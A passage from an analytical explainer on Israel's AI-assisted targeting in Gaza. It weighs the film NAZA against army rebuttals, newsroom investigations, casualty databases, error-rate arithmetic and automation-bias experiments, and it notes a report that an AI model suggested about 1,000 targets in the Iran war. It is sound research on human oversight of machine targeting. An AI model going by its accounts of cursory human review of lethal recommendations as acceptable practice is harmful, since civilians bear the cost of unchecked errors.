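The main outside criticism is that the filmmakers misunderstood their film's title. Armies are expected to estimate collateral damage under the law of war, so the estimates alone cannot prove that Israel wanted civilians to die. Sarit Zehavi, a reserve lieutenant colonel who helped develop the army's method, argues in *The truth about ‘Naza,’ or collateral damage* that the filmmakers misinterpreted an effort to prevent civilian casualties. According to Zlochin, she says planners were meant to use the estimates to change the weapon, warn residents or cancel the strike.

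Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, gave The Jerusalem Post the example of software that could help choose the direction of a strike. A bomb that hits one side of a building might put a neighbouring house in the blast area, while a bomb from the opposite direction would face open ground. A program that models both options can recommend the second.

Zehavi and Rott are right about what the estimates are for, but the officers said the army estimated civilian deaths and accepted very high numbers. A commander can use the same figure to cancel a strike or to confirm that it falls within the limit, and we can't tell from the designer's intention which happened more often. The Jerusalem Post criticizes the film's framing but similarly concludes that the dispute is about the limits, the reliability of the estimates, and what happened as the predicted toll approached the limit.

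Zlochin's strongest specific criticism is of Abraham's remark, made while promoting the film, that officers could hear babies crying in a house and "still order another strike". Under the army's procedure, intelligence officers do not order strikes, and Abraham's phrase blurs the difference between supplying information and authorising an attack. His introduction to the Lavender report had a similar fault. Correcting the phrase does not answer the allegation, though. The army says that staff present intelligence about a target to those who plan and approve the strike. If an officer heard babies crying, then either the commander knew about them or the procedure failed to pass on the most important fact about the house.

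Zlochin also objects that the filmmakers used an unfamiliar Hebrew acronym, NAZA, that sounds like a mixture of "Nazi" and "Gaza" when English already has a standard term, collateral damage estimation. The objection is weak because NAZA is the army's own word. In +972 Magazine, the directors describe the title as a critique of how Israel portrays its killing of civilians.

The army complains that the film leaves out the people who plan strikes to reduce civilian harm, the lawyers who review them and the commanders who can refuse them, as well as Hamas's practice of operating among civilians (Shapiro, 2026, *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*). When an Israeli journalist similarly complained that the film was not complex enough, its co-director Abraham asked why Israeli television had not broadcast "something complex" of its own (The Jerusalem Post, *'NAZA'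 co-director Abraham clashes with Israeli journalist over Gazan deaths*). The question does not answer the complaint, though it may be a fair criticism of Israeli television. Other Israeli filmmakers released a rebuttal, *NAZA: The Real Story*, in October (The Jerusalem Post, *Israeli filmmakers launch counter-documentary to rebut ‘NAZA’*).

### What neither side has let the other check

The army says that the filmmakers did not put their allegations to it before the premiere and then refused to give it a copy of the film. If so, this is a real failing. A journalist who alleges that an army approved 500 civilian deaths should ask the army about it first, partly because the answer might expose a mistake. The complaint is weaker for the older allegations, because the Guardian put its questions about Lavender to the army in April 2024 and the army's reply is public. Szor told Screen Daily that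 when newspapers had published earlier allegations, the army's spokesman "just denied it".

The army condemned the film, but the official who set out the seven stages had not watched all of it. The October rebuttal relied on a representative who had attended a public screening, on press coverage and on the filmmakers' own statements, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026). The rebuttal may still be correct that the film cites no directives or records. The Guardian says the investigation drew on classified documents, but the film may not show any of them.

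The army could settle several of these disputes from its own files, without the witnesses' names. It has summarised its standing procedure for identifying targets but has not published the procedure itself, the orders that set the civilian thresholds in October 2023, or any audit of how analysts used Lavender. Some of this is legitimately secret, since Hamas would learn from it, but the secrecy makes the army's description of its safeguards as hard to verify as the anonymous testimony it objects to. Writing for RUSI, Noah Sylvia similarly argued that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without full access to the army's systems.

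The army also objects that it cannot assess the credibility of anonymous sources, but those sources have good reason to withhold their names. Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, said the army would use "every tool at our disposal" against the film and would consider legal action against "those involved in it", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*. The culture minister accused the directors of treason, and crowds gathered outside the home of Szor's family, some chanting for the death penalty.

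## What other evidence bears on the dispute?

In addition to what Abraham's witnesses and the army's spokesmen have said about how Israel chose its targets, three large news organisations have found their own witnesses, two sets of data from inside the army have come to light, and researchers have counted and often named the dead. This evidence makes it hard to doubt that some officers gave targets only cursory approval in the first weeks of the war, but it is much less useful for working out how many people died as a result.

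### What other newsrooms found

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes the largest investigation, by The New York Times. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets, and reviewed dozens of military records. A Washington Post report from the same month, reprinted by the NZ Herald, draws on documents and on more than a dozen people who knew the systems. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), published two months later, describes a third investigation. The longer Associated Press version lists among its sources six current and former members of the army, three of them reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of American technology companies.

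Most of these people are anonymous too, and some may also have talked to Abraham, so we can't simply add them to his six. But they held a wider range of posts. The army complained that the witnesses in *NAZA* had seen only the first stage of a strike, and that complaint is harder to make against a group that includes people who approved or carried out strikes.

Each investigation supports part of both accounts:

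| Investigation | Closer to the officers' account | Closer to the army's account |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times (Kingsley) | In some units, a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm a man as a militant | Some officers confirmed a man only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing |
| The Washington Post (NZ Herald) | The army halved the evidence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction, and some soldiers used none | Vetting a suggestion could take as long as five hours |
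| Associated Press | A reviewer missed a machine's translation error | Another officer caught it |

At least eight officers told The New York Times that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. That would explain some of the disagreement between the two sides, since B. could have spent 20 seconds on a name while an analyst elsewhere spent an afternoon listening to calls. But nobody has published how many units worked each way, so the share of targets that received only cursory approval is unknown.

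Two people told The Washington Post that at the start of the war, the army cut the number of pieces of human intelligence an analyst needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier told the paper that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction at all. If the rule still required one piece of intelligence, those troops were breaking it, which is how the army would explain any case of relying on Lavender alone. But another of the Post's sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This account describes what the rule was, rather than a breach of it, and it matches what Abraham's officers said.

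According to the same report, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory" early in the war, and vetting a suggestion from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. Even three minutes is nine times as long as B. spent. He may have worked under looser rules than these analysts, or the Post's sources may have counted steps he left to others.

An analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but the reports that senior commanders received did not distinguish between findings from an algorithm and those from a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the people writing the reports knew which were which. A commander who wanted to be more careful with the software's suggestions could not have identified them from these reports. This weakens the army's argument that later stages of approval made up for mistakes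 in the first.

The Associated Press found examples of such mistakes. An intelligence officer said that a program had mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on a grenade launcher's tube. The person verifying the translation did not notice at first, and people who were only talking about payments could have ended up on target lists, but the officer happened to be there and caught the error. He also found that the only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals", which turned out to be an exam list with at least 1,000 students' names. A person stopped the error in both cases, as the army says its procedure ensures, but in the first case the procedure had already failed and the officer caught the error by chance.

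### New details about the software

Sixteen soldiers and officials told The New York Times about databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that list suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. On its own, this supports the army's description of Lavender as a database. But three people told The Washington Post that Lavender scored each person on how likely he was to be a militant, and an officer who had used the systems told the Associated Press that Lavender ranked people from 0 to 100. The last two accounts contradict the army's statement in April 2024 that it had no AI for predicting who is a terrorist.

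The same sources also name some of the features behind the score, which outsiders had mostly inferred from the Unit 8200 commander's book. The Post's sources confirm the book's examples, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, and say that being named in Hamas's files also counts. The Associated Press's officer adds family ties, such as having a father who served time as a militant. A son who never joined a militant group himself would carry that part of the score for life.

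The Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that collects estimates from many algorithms. If Lavender is one of them, the two systems' suggestions about a man and his house would not be independent evidence.

The army has also returned somewhat to describing its AI tools as producing targets. It avoided such language in its 2024 explanation, but in 2025 it told Mednick and colleagues that the tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy".

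### The orders on civilian deaths

The New York Times's most important finding is that military leaders chose to loosen the limits on risk to civilians. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, they gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The army's protocols had four levels of risk: no civilians, up to five, up to 10 and up to 20. The order made the highest level standard. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry.

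This fits A.'s recollection of a limit of 20 that later came down. It also fits the army's argument that the numbers determine who may approve a strike, since officers could exceed 10 with permission. It doesn't show whether officers weighed the strikes below the limit, as the army says they had to. A dozen officers recalled that some colleagues became less strict about protocol after the Hamas attack.

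Late on 8 October, a second order allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The leadership removed that cap two days later. The disputed claim in *NAZA* that "there was approval for 500" may refer to this order, if the interviewee misremembered the daily total as the figure for one strike. This is only a guess, since he had just been describing a map of individual buildings.

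Four officers involved in target selection said that senior generals, and sometimes politicians, occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them cited the attack on Ibrahim Biari in northern Gaza in late October 2023, which Airwars estimates killed at least 125 other people. The army denies approving any such strike aimed at a single commander. In April 2025 The New York Times reported that officers had located Biari with an AI tool that estimated where he was calling from. So people decided to kill him and accepted the toll, and the software helped find him.

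### Two sets of army data

The first set of evidence is the block-by-block data that Human Rights Watch found on the army's evacuation website. *Gaza* (2024), the Human Rights Watch statement announcing the find, links the data to systems for tracking the evacuation and for projecting how much civilian harm an attack in a given area would cause. The army seems to have published the data by mistake, so this evidence does not depend on anyone's memory or willingness to disclose it.

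The data is good evidence that the army kept population estimates block by block. Seventeen soldiers and officials separately told The New York Times that officers routinely used such estimates to work out how many people were in a building. A soldier told The Washington Post that his or her unit had done this for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. If the software estimated that a quarter or less of a building's residents remained, it showed a green light, and the case could then go to a commander. But the data has no bearing on how Lavender scored anyone or how long an officer looked at a name. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the army had used the tools, and the army did not answer its letter.

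An Israeli strike on 16 November 2023 shows how badly the method could fail. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City before the war. Dozens of relatives then moved in, while most of the neighbourhood left. According to Kingsley, the formula would have suggested that only a handful of people remained. Two surviving brothers say that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. Phone service had failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so even tracing the residents' phones might have found nobody. The army said it was aiming at a tunnel, and nothing published connects the strike with Lavender.

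Officers could have found such failures by counting the dead after a strike. Eleven officers involved in target selection said the army rarely tried to count them, even when it reviewed a strike. Their account supports Abraham's sources over the army, which recently described a separate unit that assesses every result.

The second set of data comes from a classified Israeli army database of named fighters. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, gives the database's totals but not the names. +972 is Abraham's own magazine, but the numbers are the army's, and the army confirmed that the database exists. In May 2025 the database held 47,653 people whom Military Intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It listed 7,330 of them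 as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in total.

The Gaza Health Ministry's death toll at the time was about 53,000. The journalists assumed that it included all the dead fighters and that everyone else was a civilian:

(53,000 − 8,900) ÷ 53,000 = 83%

If only the certain deaths are counted, the civilian share is 86%. *The Human Toll of the Gaza War* (Crawford 2025), a study for Brown University's Costs of War project, puts the share at about 80%, but it uses the same database, so it is not independent confirmation.

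The calculation may overstate the civilian share. The intelligence sources themselves said that more fighters had died than the database recorded. The database leaves out fighters whom nobody could identify and people who fought without formally belonging to either group. But the ministry probably missed many deaths, and if most of those were civilians, the true share would be higher than 83%.

The army did not dispute the figures in its first statement, but three weeks later it asked to "rephrase" and called them incorrect, without giving correct ones. By January 2026 it had a much higher estimate of about 25,000 dead Hamas fighters, according to All Israel News' *Gaza death toll*. Based on that estimate and the ministry's total of 71,667 for that month, about 65% of the dead would be civilians.

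Both numbers could be right only if the database had missed an enormous number of fighters or if many more had died after May 2025. Israeli officials had claimed earlier in the war that two civilians died for every militant, which would still mean that most of the people the army killed were civilians. For that ratio to have held in May 2025, about 17,700 fighters would have to have died, twice as many as the army could name. An official security source told the journalists that the army's early totals relied on commanders' reports of whom they had killed, and that the named list was the only count it could stand behind. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." The list of names is the better evidence, though the 83% figure is less precise than it looks.

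The database also bears on Lavender's accuracy, though the argument over civilian deaths has obscured this. According to the sources, its names come from documents that the army took from Hamas and Islamic Jihad, although the journalists could not verify this. If so, there really were more than 37,000 operatives in Gaza, so the size of Lavender's list was not in itself a sign of error. The two lists may still name quite different people. Comparing them name by name would give a far better estimate of Lavender's error rate than the army's early sample of a few hundred, but only the army can do this.

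### Who died

Airwars, the London group that records civilian harm, draws its evidence from outside the army. It gathers local reports, social media posts and testimony about each strike and, where possible, matches the victims with the Health Ministry's lists. Its *Patterns of harm analysis* covers 25 days of October 2023, in which Airwars recorded at least 1,900 children killed by Israeli action, nearly seven times as many as in the deadliest month for children it had previously documented. More than nine in ten of the women and children died in residential buildings. When civilians died alongside relatives, an average of at least 15 family members died.

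That is roughly what we would expect from the officers' testimony. An army that bombs men at home, either at night or whenever phone tracking shows they have arrived, will kill families together. But an army could produce the same pattern without software, by working through a paper list of addresses.

Casualty records can document a strike's victims in detail but may not show how the target was chosen. On 23 October 2023, at about 1:20 p.m., an explosion destroyed the al-Aidi family's three-storey house in Rafah. Airwars lists at least 47 civilians killed, 28 of them children, and gives most of their names and ages. Some had fled there from northern Gaza because they thought it was safer. All the local sources that named an attacker named Israel. The record does not identify a target. Nobody outside the army can tell whether Lavender had marked someone in the house, the Gospel had suggested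 the building, an analyst had found it without either system, or the bomb was meant for somewhere else.

The overall death toll is less controversial than it used to be. For much of the war, Israel accused the Health Ministry of inflating its figures. In January 2026, military officials told Israeli journalists that about 70,000 Gazans had died, not counting the missing (ABC57's *Israeli military reportedly acknowledges 70,000 killed in Gaza*). An army spokesperson then said that the published details did not reflect official data, so only the officials, not the army as an institution, had accepted the figure. In early December 2026, the Palestinian news agency WAFA put the toll at 74,812 (*Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression*). The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, and its total includes deaths from ground fighting and shootings as well as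 air strikes.

United Nations bodies have reached severe conclusions about the war, but their findings add little evidence about the software. In November 2024 a UN special committee on Israeli practices in the occupied territories criticised AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. Israel does not cooperate with that committee, so its members have probably seen no more of Lavender than other outsiders. In September 2025 a UN inquiry, which Crawford cites, found Israel responsible for genocide. It was judging the conduct of the state as a whole, so its finding does not settle how officers treated the names Lavender gave them.

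### Why high civilian deaths do not identify the cause

Suppose an army strikes 100 homes, and each strike kills the suspected fighter it was aimed at and five civilians. If every suspect really is a fighter, 500 of the 600 dead are civilians, or 83%. If ten of the suspects are civilians too, the share rises to 85%. A 10% error rate would therefore hardly change the civilian share of deaths, even though it would mean ten civilians were targeted by mistake.

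The share depends much more on how many other people die in each strike:

| Others killed with each suspect | No suspects misidentified | 10% misidentified | 50% misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 5 | 83% | 85% | 92% |
| 15 | 94% | 94% | 97% |

These cases are invented, and one matches the database figure only by coincidence. But they show why a high civilian share is poor evidence that Lavender was inaccurate. A perfect list with a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per target would produce a higher civilian share than a very bad list with a limit of one.

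The limits, the choice to strike homes, the size of the bombs and Hamas's conduct all affect how many others are killed. Bombs of 1,000 and 2,000 pounds made up 90% of the munitions Israel dropped in the first two weeks, according to Kingsley. Hamas hides fighters, weapons and tunnel entrances in residential buildings, and an attack on any of those endangers the neighbours whether a person or a program suggested the target.

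One case comes close to separating the effect of the army's rules from the effect of its software. Israel tried to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, in August 2014. Officers phoned neighbours to warn them, then dropped a small projectile on the roof, and everybody escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 the air force bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting, and killed him and 20 members of his family. The army had known who he was for at least nine years, so it did not need Lavender to mark him. The most visible change was in the army's willingness to kill the people around him.

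The timing also counts against blaming Lavender for most of the civilian deaths. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data from the conflict monitor ACLED on the offensive that Israel resumed in March 2025. The civilian share of deaths was among the highest of the war, even though, according to Abraham's sources, the army had long since stopped generating junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes.

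Software may have affected the number of strikes more than the share of civilians killed in each. Eleven officers and officials told The New York Times that the air force went through much of its vetted target bank within days. Two people told The Washington Post that the army then used the Gospel to generate hundreds of additional targets, which let it keep bombing without a pause. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months. If the army had run short of targets, as it did in earlier wars, it might have slowed down or, as in 2014, bombed worse targets. It is therefore impossible to say how many deaths the Gospel caused, but the accounts given to the newspapers, as well as the timing, support the claim that it sustained the pace of bombing.

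### Lebanon and Iran

There is much less evidence about Israel's use of targeting software outside Gaza. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that, according to an Israeli intelligence officer, AI had helped to pinpoint all targets over the previous three years. If he was right, those targets included the ones bombed in Lebanon in the autumn of 2024. He did not say that Lavender or the Gospel was involved, and "help to pinpoint" could mean anything from translating a phone call to suggesting a house as a target.

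The officer was discussing an earlier strike, in November 2023, on a car in southern Lebanon. It killed three sisters aged 10, 12 and 14 and their grandmother as the family fled the border fighting. He thought that AI had probably identified a residence and that other intelligence had placed a person there before the car left. People in the target room would then have decided to strike. He said the mistake could have happened at any point, and that a person might have chosen the wrong vehicle. A second source confirmed that the strike was an error. The army denied using AI during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

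Most of the published detail about AI targeting in the 2026 American and Israeli war against Iran concerns American systems. The US military used AI at scale to select targets, and Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Palantir's Maven system, suggested about 1,000 on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In late February an American missile hit a school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share it. People familiar with the campaign blamed the human analysts who had built the target lists before the war, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Israel may have used the Gospel or a system derived from it in that war, but neither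 its army nor any of its officers has said so publicly.

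## How much can a human reviewer check at the reported volume and speed?

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each name can check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. That is about 26 eight-hour days for one officer, or less than three days for a team of ten. The calculation assumes that someone looks at every name once, without pausing between them. Both figures come from the officers who spoke to Abraham, and both are uncertain, because the 20 seconds is one man's account of his own work and the 37,000 was a peak.

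The workload can also be estimated from the army's count of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days of the war. That is about 430 a day, or one every three and a half minutes around the clock, though many of the targets were not people Lavender had marked. The count is easy to confuse with the Gaza Health Ministry's death toll for the first six weeks, which was also about 15,000.

### Did the volume force officers to hurry?

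The Washington Post's sources said vetting a suggestion took between three minutes and five hours, and that about 300 soldiers staffed the "target factory". The table applies those figures, B.'s 20 seconds and an invented middle case of one hour to the two workloads, based on eight-hour shifts.

| Time per target | Hours of work for 37,000 names | Days for 300 people to clear the list | People needed each day for 430 targets |
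|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | less than 1 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | less than 1 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 15 | 54 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 77 | 269 |

If all 300 soldiers had done nothing else, they could have checked every name on the list in about two weeks, at one hour per name. Checking only the targets the army was about to hit would have been much less work. Even at five hours per target, it would have taken fewer people than the target factory reportedly had.

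The 300 also had to prepare the targets, and many of them may not have been qualified to judge whether a man was a fighter. A second reviewer would double the hours. Strikes also came in bursts, with nearly 540 targets a day in the first five days. Still, if the army could find a few dozen qualified analysts a day, it could have spent an hour on each target it struck, so the volume alone does not explain the 20 seconds.

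B.'s own account also suggests that the short check was a choice about priorities. He did "dozens" of names a day, and 60 names at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. An eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each. He presumably spent the rest of the day on other tasks, perhaps on later steps for the same targets. He told Abraham that officers skipped independent reviews to save time and keep up mass production.

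The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) instead describes the 20 seconds as the review of a "time constrained target", someone the software has just picked up and whom the army must hit quickly. Such a deadline would excuse some haste, but it doesn't fit B.'s account. He was confirming that people on a list were men, and the air force bombed the houses at 5 a.m., so he could have spent ten minutes on a name without losing the target. The newspaper may have confused two procedures, since one of the specialists it quotes gives B.'s version, in which the 20 seconds were spent checking the target's sex.

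The lawyers' workload is harder to judge. Noah Sylvia, writing for RUSI, thinks it unlikely that a military lawyer rigorously examined every strike, given how many there were. Tal Mimran estimates that the army had at most 50 lawyers on a rotating watch. If all 50 had worked every day on only these targets, each would have had eight or nine a day, or nearly an hour per target. With a third of them on duty at a time and other questions coming in, they would have had less time for each target. Sylvia's doubt therefore looks reasonable, though these figures don't prove it.

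### What the 10% figure measured

The 10% error rate comes from a random sample of several hundred names that intelligence staff checked by hand about two weeks into the war. It is the share of names on the list that were wrong, not the share of Gaza's residents the software misjudged or the share of strikes that killed the wrong man, and it leaves out any fighters Lavender missed.

A 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 names would be 3,700 people. If the sample had 300 names, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. Both the estimate and the range assume that the list at its peak was as accurate as the one the staff sampled.

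The army also did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked. If it had attacked under a quarter of the 37,000 by 10 November, a 10% error rate would mean that fewer than about 900 of the men attacked by then were misidentified, not counting the relatives and neighbours who died with them. Nobody has published enough to extend the estimate past that date.

Sampling error matters much less than how a mistake is defined. The sample was reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", but Abraham also writes that a tenth of the targets did not belong to Hamas's military wing, which is a different test. A hypothetical list of 1,000 people might include 850 fighters, 50 police officers or rescue workers on the Hamas government's payroll, and 100 people with no connection to Hamas. That list would be 10% wrong by the first test and 15% wrong by the second.

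It is also unclear what the staff checked Lavender's choices against, though they presumably used the army's own files. If a phone had changed hands and the files still attached its old calls to the new owner, a checker could have confirmed Lavender's choice of the wrong man, and the true error rate would be above 10%. The true rate could also be lower, if checkers counted every man whose membership they could not confirm as a mistake. There may have been many such men, because Israel had not tracked junior operatives before the war.

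Screen Daily reports that, according to *NAZA*, the army considered a 15% error rate acceptable, but it does not explain what the rate measured. The 15% was apparently a limit, and a list found to be 10% wrong would fall within it. The film's figure therefore neither contradicts the older finding of 10% nor confirms it. There is no evidence that the 15% is the older result under the stricter definition illustrated by the invented list.

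Neither percentage seems to cover strikes on the right man's house when he was out. The film's directors write in +972 Magazine that this happened "in many cases", but they give no rate.

Outside specialists told The National that Israeli officers routinely act on 80% confidence. One of them, Chris Daniels, a former British army officer who works for a machine-learning company, said the bar might be 95% for a low-value target and as low as 60% for an important one. He was passing on what others had told him, so this is weak evidence. But an 80% bar would be compatible with a list that is 90% right, because the list would also include people who scored 90 or 99, who raise the average. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the names just above the bar would be wrong about one time in five. A reviewer's time would do the most good on those names, but B. gave every name the same 20 seconds.

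### How a program that rarely errs can fill a tenth of its list with civilians

A tenth sounds like the record of a careless program. Measured against the whole population, though, the same program would look extremely accurate.

Gaza had about 2.3 million residents. The army's later database named 47,653 fighters, which leaves about 2.25 million civilians. If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 3,700 of them were civilians, it wrongly marked about one civilian in 600. A tenth of the people on the list would still be civilians, because civilians so outnumber fighters that even a tiny fraction of them is a large number of people.

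The example makes the software look a little too accurate. Most of those 2.25 million people were women and children, whom hardly anyone would mistake for members of an armed wing. Among the roughly 600,000 adult men, 3,700 mistakes would be closer to one civilian in 150.

Small changes in the error rate have large effects on the list. Suppose that Lavender always finds the same 33,300 fighters, and only its rate of mistakes about civilians changes:

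| Civilians wrongly marked | Civilians on the list | Length of the list | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,250 | 35,550 | 6% |
| 1 in 600 | 3,750 | 37,050 | 10% |
| 1 in 200 | 11,250 | 44,550 | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 22,500 | 55,800 | 40% |

A looser threshold would also find some more fighters, so the error rate would rise more slowly than this. But an officer at a screen sees only a series of names that the program has flagged as suspicious. Unless he examines the evidence, a list that is 25% wrong looks much like one that is 10% wrong.

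### What checking for a man's voice removes

Abraham's sources said the only required check for junior suspects was that the target was male. If 100 of every 1,000 names from Lavender were mistakes, and 20 of those 100 were women, the check would remove those 20. That would leave 80 mistakes among 980 names, lowering the error rate from 10% to 8.2%. At the same proportions, nearly 3,000 mistakes would remain on the full list of 37,000.

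The figure of 20 women is invented. It is below half because the people Lavender wrongly marked resembled fighters, and the sources' examples lean towards men: police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. All the men among them would pass the check, as would any man a militant had given his phone to. If mistakes fell equally on men and women, the check would remove 50 of the 100 and look much more useful.

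In the example, 1,000 checks take about five and a half hours and find 20 mistakes, or one for every 17 minutes of work. That is a reasonable rate, but once officers have ruled out the women, repeating the 20-second check for a male voice would find no more mistakes, however many officers did it.

The check could also lead an officer to reject a correct target. If a fighter's wife was holding his phone, an officer who heard her voice might conclude that Lavender had marked a woman.

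### What a real check would need

An officer who wanted to find the other 80 mistakes would need several things that B. apparently lacked:

- Evidence: He would need the reports behind the score, including some that did not come from the man's phone. Sylvia argues that analysts and commanders must understand how and why a model produced a target, and that another kind of intelligence should corroborate it unless the model is nearly certain.
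- Time: He would need long enough to look for an innocent explanation, such as a second-hand phone, a shared name or a job with the rescue service.
- Independence: Somebody should reach a view without first seeing the score. A second report helps only if it does not go back to the same intercepted calls.
- Power to refuse: Rejecting a name must be a normal thing to do. B. said that commanders constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us", so an officer who rejected many names would have been adding to the shortage.
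- Feedback: He would need to learn whom the strikes killed, and the records would have to show which targets came from software.

How long the first of these takes depends on what kind of program Lavender is. The Israeli army told The National that Lavender was "a rules-based machine" whose sources were always human. If so, the screen could show which rule a man had met, and an officer might be able to check that in a few minutes. Colonel Yoav's lecture instead described a program that learned from examples. When a program combines hundreds of small clues, there is no such short reason to check, and the officer would have to rebuild the case from the underlying reports.

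Other armies also have difficulty getting feedback. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes. Without that record, an army can't tell which of its known mistakes involved AI.

The army's own sample is the best evidence that people could have found many of Lavender's mistakes. If intelligence staff had checked the entire list in the same way, they would have identified about 3,700 people who failed their own standard. Instead, the army took the sample's result as a reason to stop checking. One source said that an officer might not know that the machine was right, but "you know that statistically it's fine".

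An army could test its reviewers by secretly adding the names of known civilians to the queue and counting how many they rejected. If reviewers checked only that the target was male, as B. described, they would have approved every male civilian added to the queue.

### Do people overrule a machine when they can?

Sylvia suggests that the shallow reviews came from fatigue, pressure to approve targets and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough scrutiny. Experiments outside Israel support the explanation based on automation bias.

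Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave more than 500 people control of a simulated armed drone. Each participant saw a series of pictures, each shown for less than a second with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it was enemy or civilian. After a robot gave its own answer, the participant could change theirs and then decided whether to fire.

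The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first of two experiments and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

The participants were not intelligence officers, and nobody's life depended on their choices. They also had little more than a glimpse to go on, so trusting a robot that might have seen better was not foolish. Lavender's suggestions were far from random, and an officer who accepted them all would have been right most of the time. Still, the participants' readiness to give up their own judgement is relevant to Lavender. They had at least formed one before hearing from the robot, whereas B. started with Lavender's choice and had no duty to form an opinion about the man.

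More time and training reduce the problem less than one might hope. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted mistakes in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others.

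The doctors had over 12 minutes a case, nearly 40 times as long as B. spent on a name. They also had the relevant facts and professional knowledge. Bad advice still misled them, though they kept most of their accuracy. The trial was small and used paper cases, and a diagnosis is not much like an identification from phone records. Neither experiment varied the time limit, so they cannot show how many more mistakes Israeli officers would have caught in ten minutes than in 20 seconds. But they suggest that more time with the same screen would not have been enough without independent evidence.

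### Was checking by hand any better?

Defenders of the software can reply that people who choose targets by hand also hurry and make mistakes. According to Screen Daily, a soldier in *NAZA* prefers AI to "someone whose friend was killed by Hamas", much as B. argued about grieving soldiers. An Israeli source who had worked on AI and intelligence told The National that people "will always make mistakes under the stress of combat", and called the idea that AI was killing large numbers of innocent people "fantastical".

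This is a serious reply. Nobody has published an error rate for Israel's manual targeting, so it is impossible to know whether 10% was better or worse than the earlier rate.

It is fairer to compare Lavender with officers trying to identify tens of thousands of junior suspects by hand, in a hurry, soon after the Hamas attack, than with the careful vetting of earlier wars, which covered only a few dozen senior men. Those officers might well have done worse than Lavender, though more likely they could not have identified that many people at all.

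That leaves scale as the main difference. Suppose officers working by hand picked 50 targets and got 30% of them wrong, marking 15 people by mistake. A program with a third of that error rate would mark 3,700 people by mistake if it produced 37,000 names, almost 250 times as many. Commanders chose that scale when they decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, but the software made the choice practical.

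Checking did not speed up as much as nomination. A former military leader said that one of the army's tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the NZ Herald. If a week means 40 working hours, that is 80 times faster. When an officer has to read the reports behind a suggestion, that work speeds up far less, so checking grows from a modest share of the total effort to most of it and becomes an obvious place to save time.

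Analysts and programs also make different kinds of mistakes. A tired analyst makes scattered mistakes, and a colleague will probably make different ones. If a program treats one rescue crew's calls as suspicious, it will tend to do the same for every rescue crew in Gaza. Someone has to look for such an error to find it, but it is then easier to correct than scattered mistakes.

B. saw the machine's lack of emotion as a point in its favour. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Having software choose the names instead of grieving soldiers may reduce mistakes made in anger, but it also removes some of the discomfort that might make an officer check a name again.

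### Could later stages catch the mistakes?

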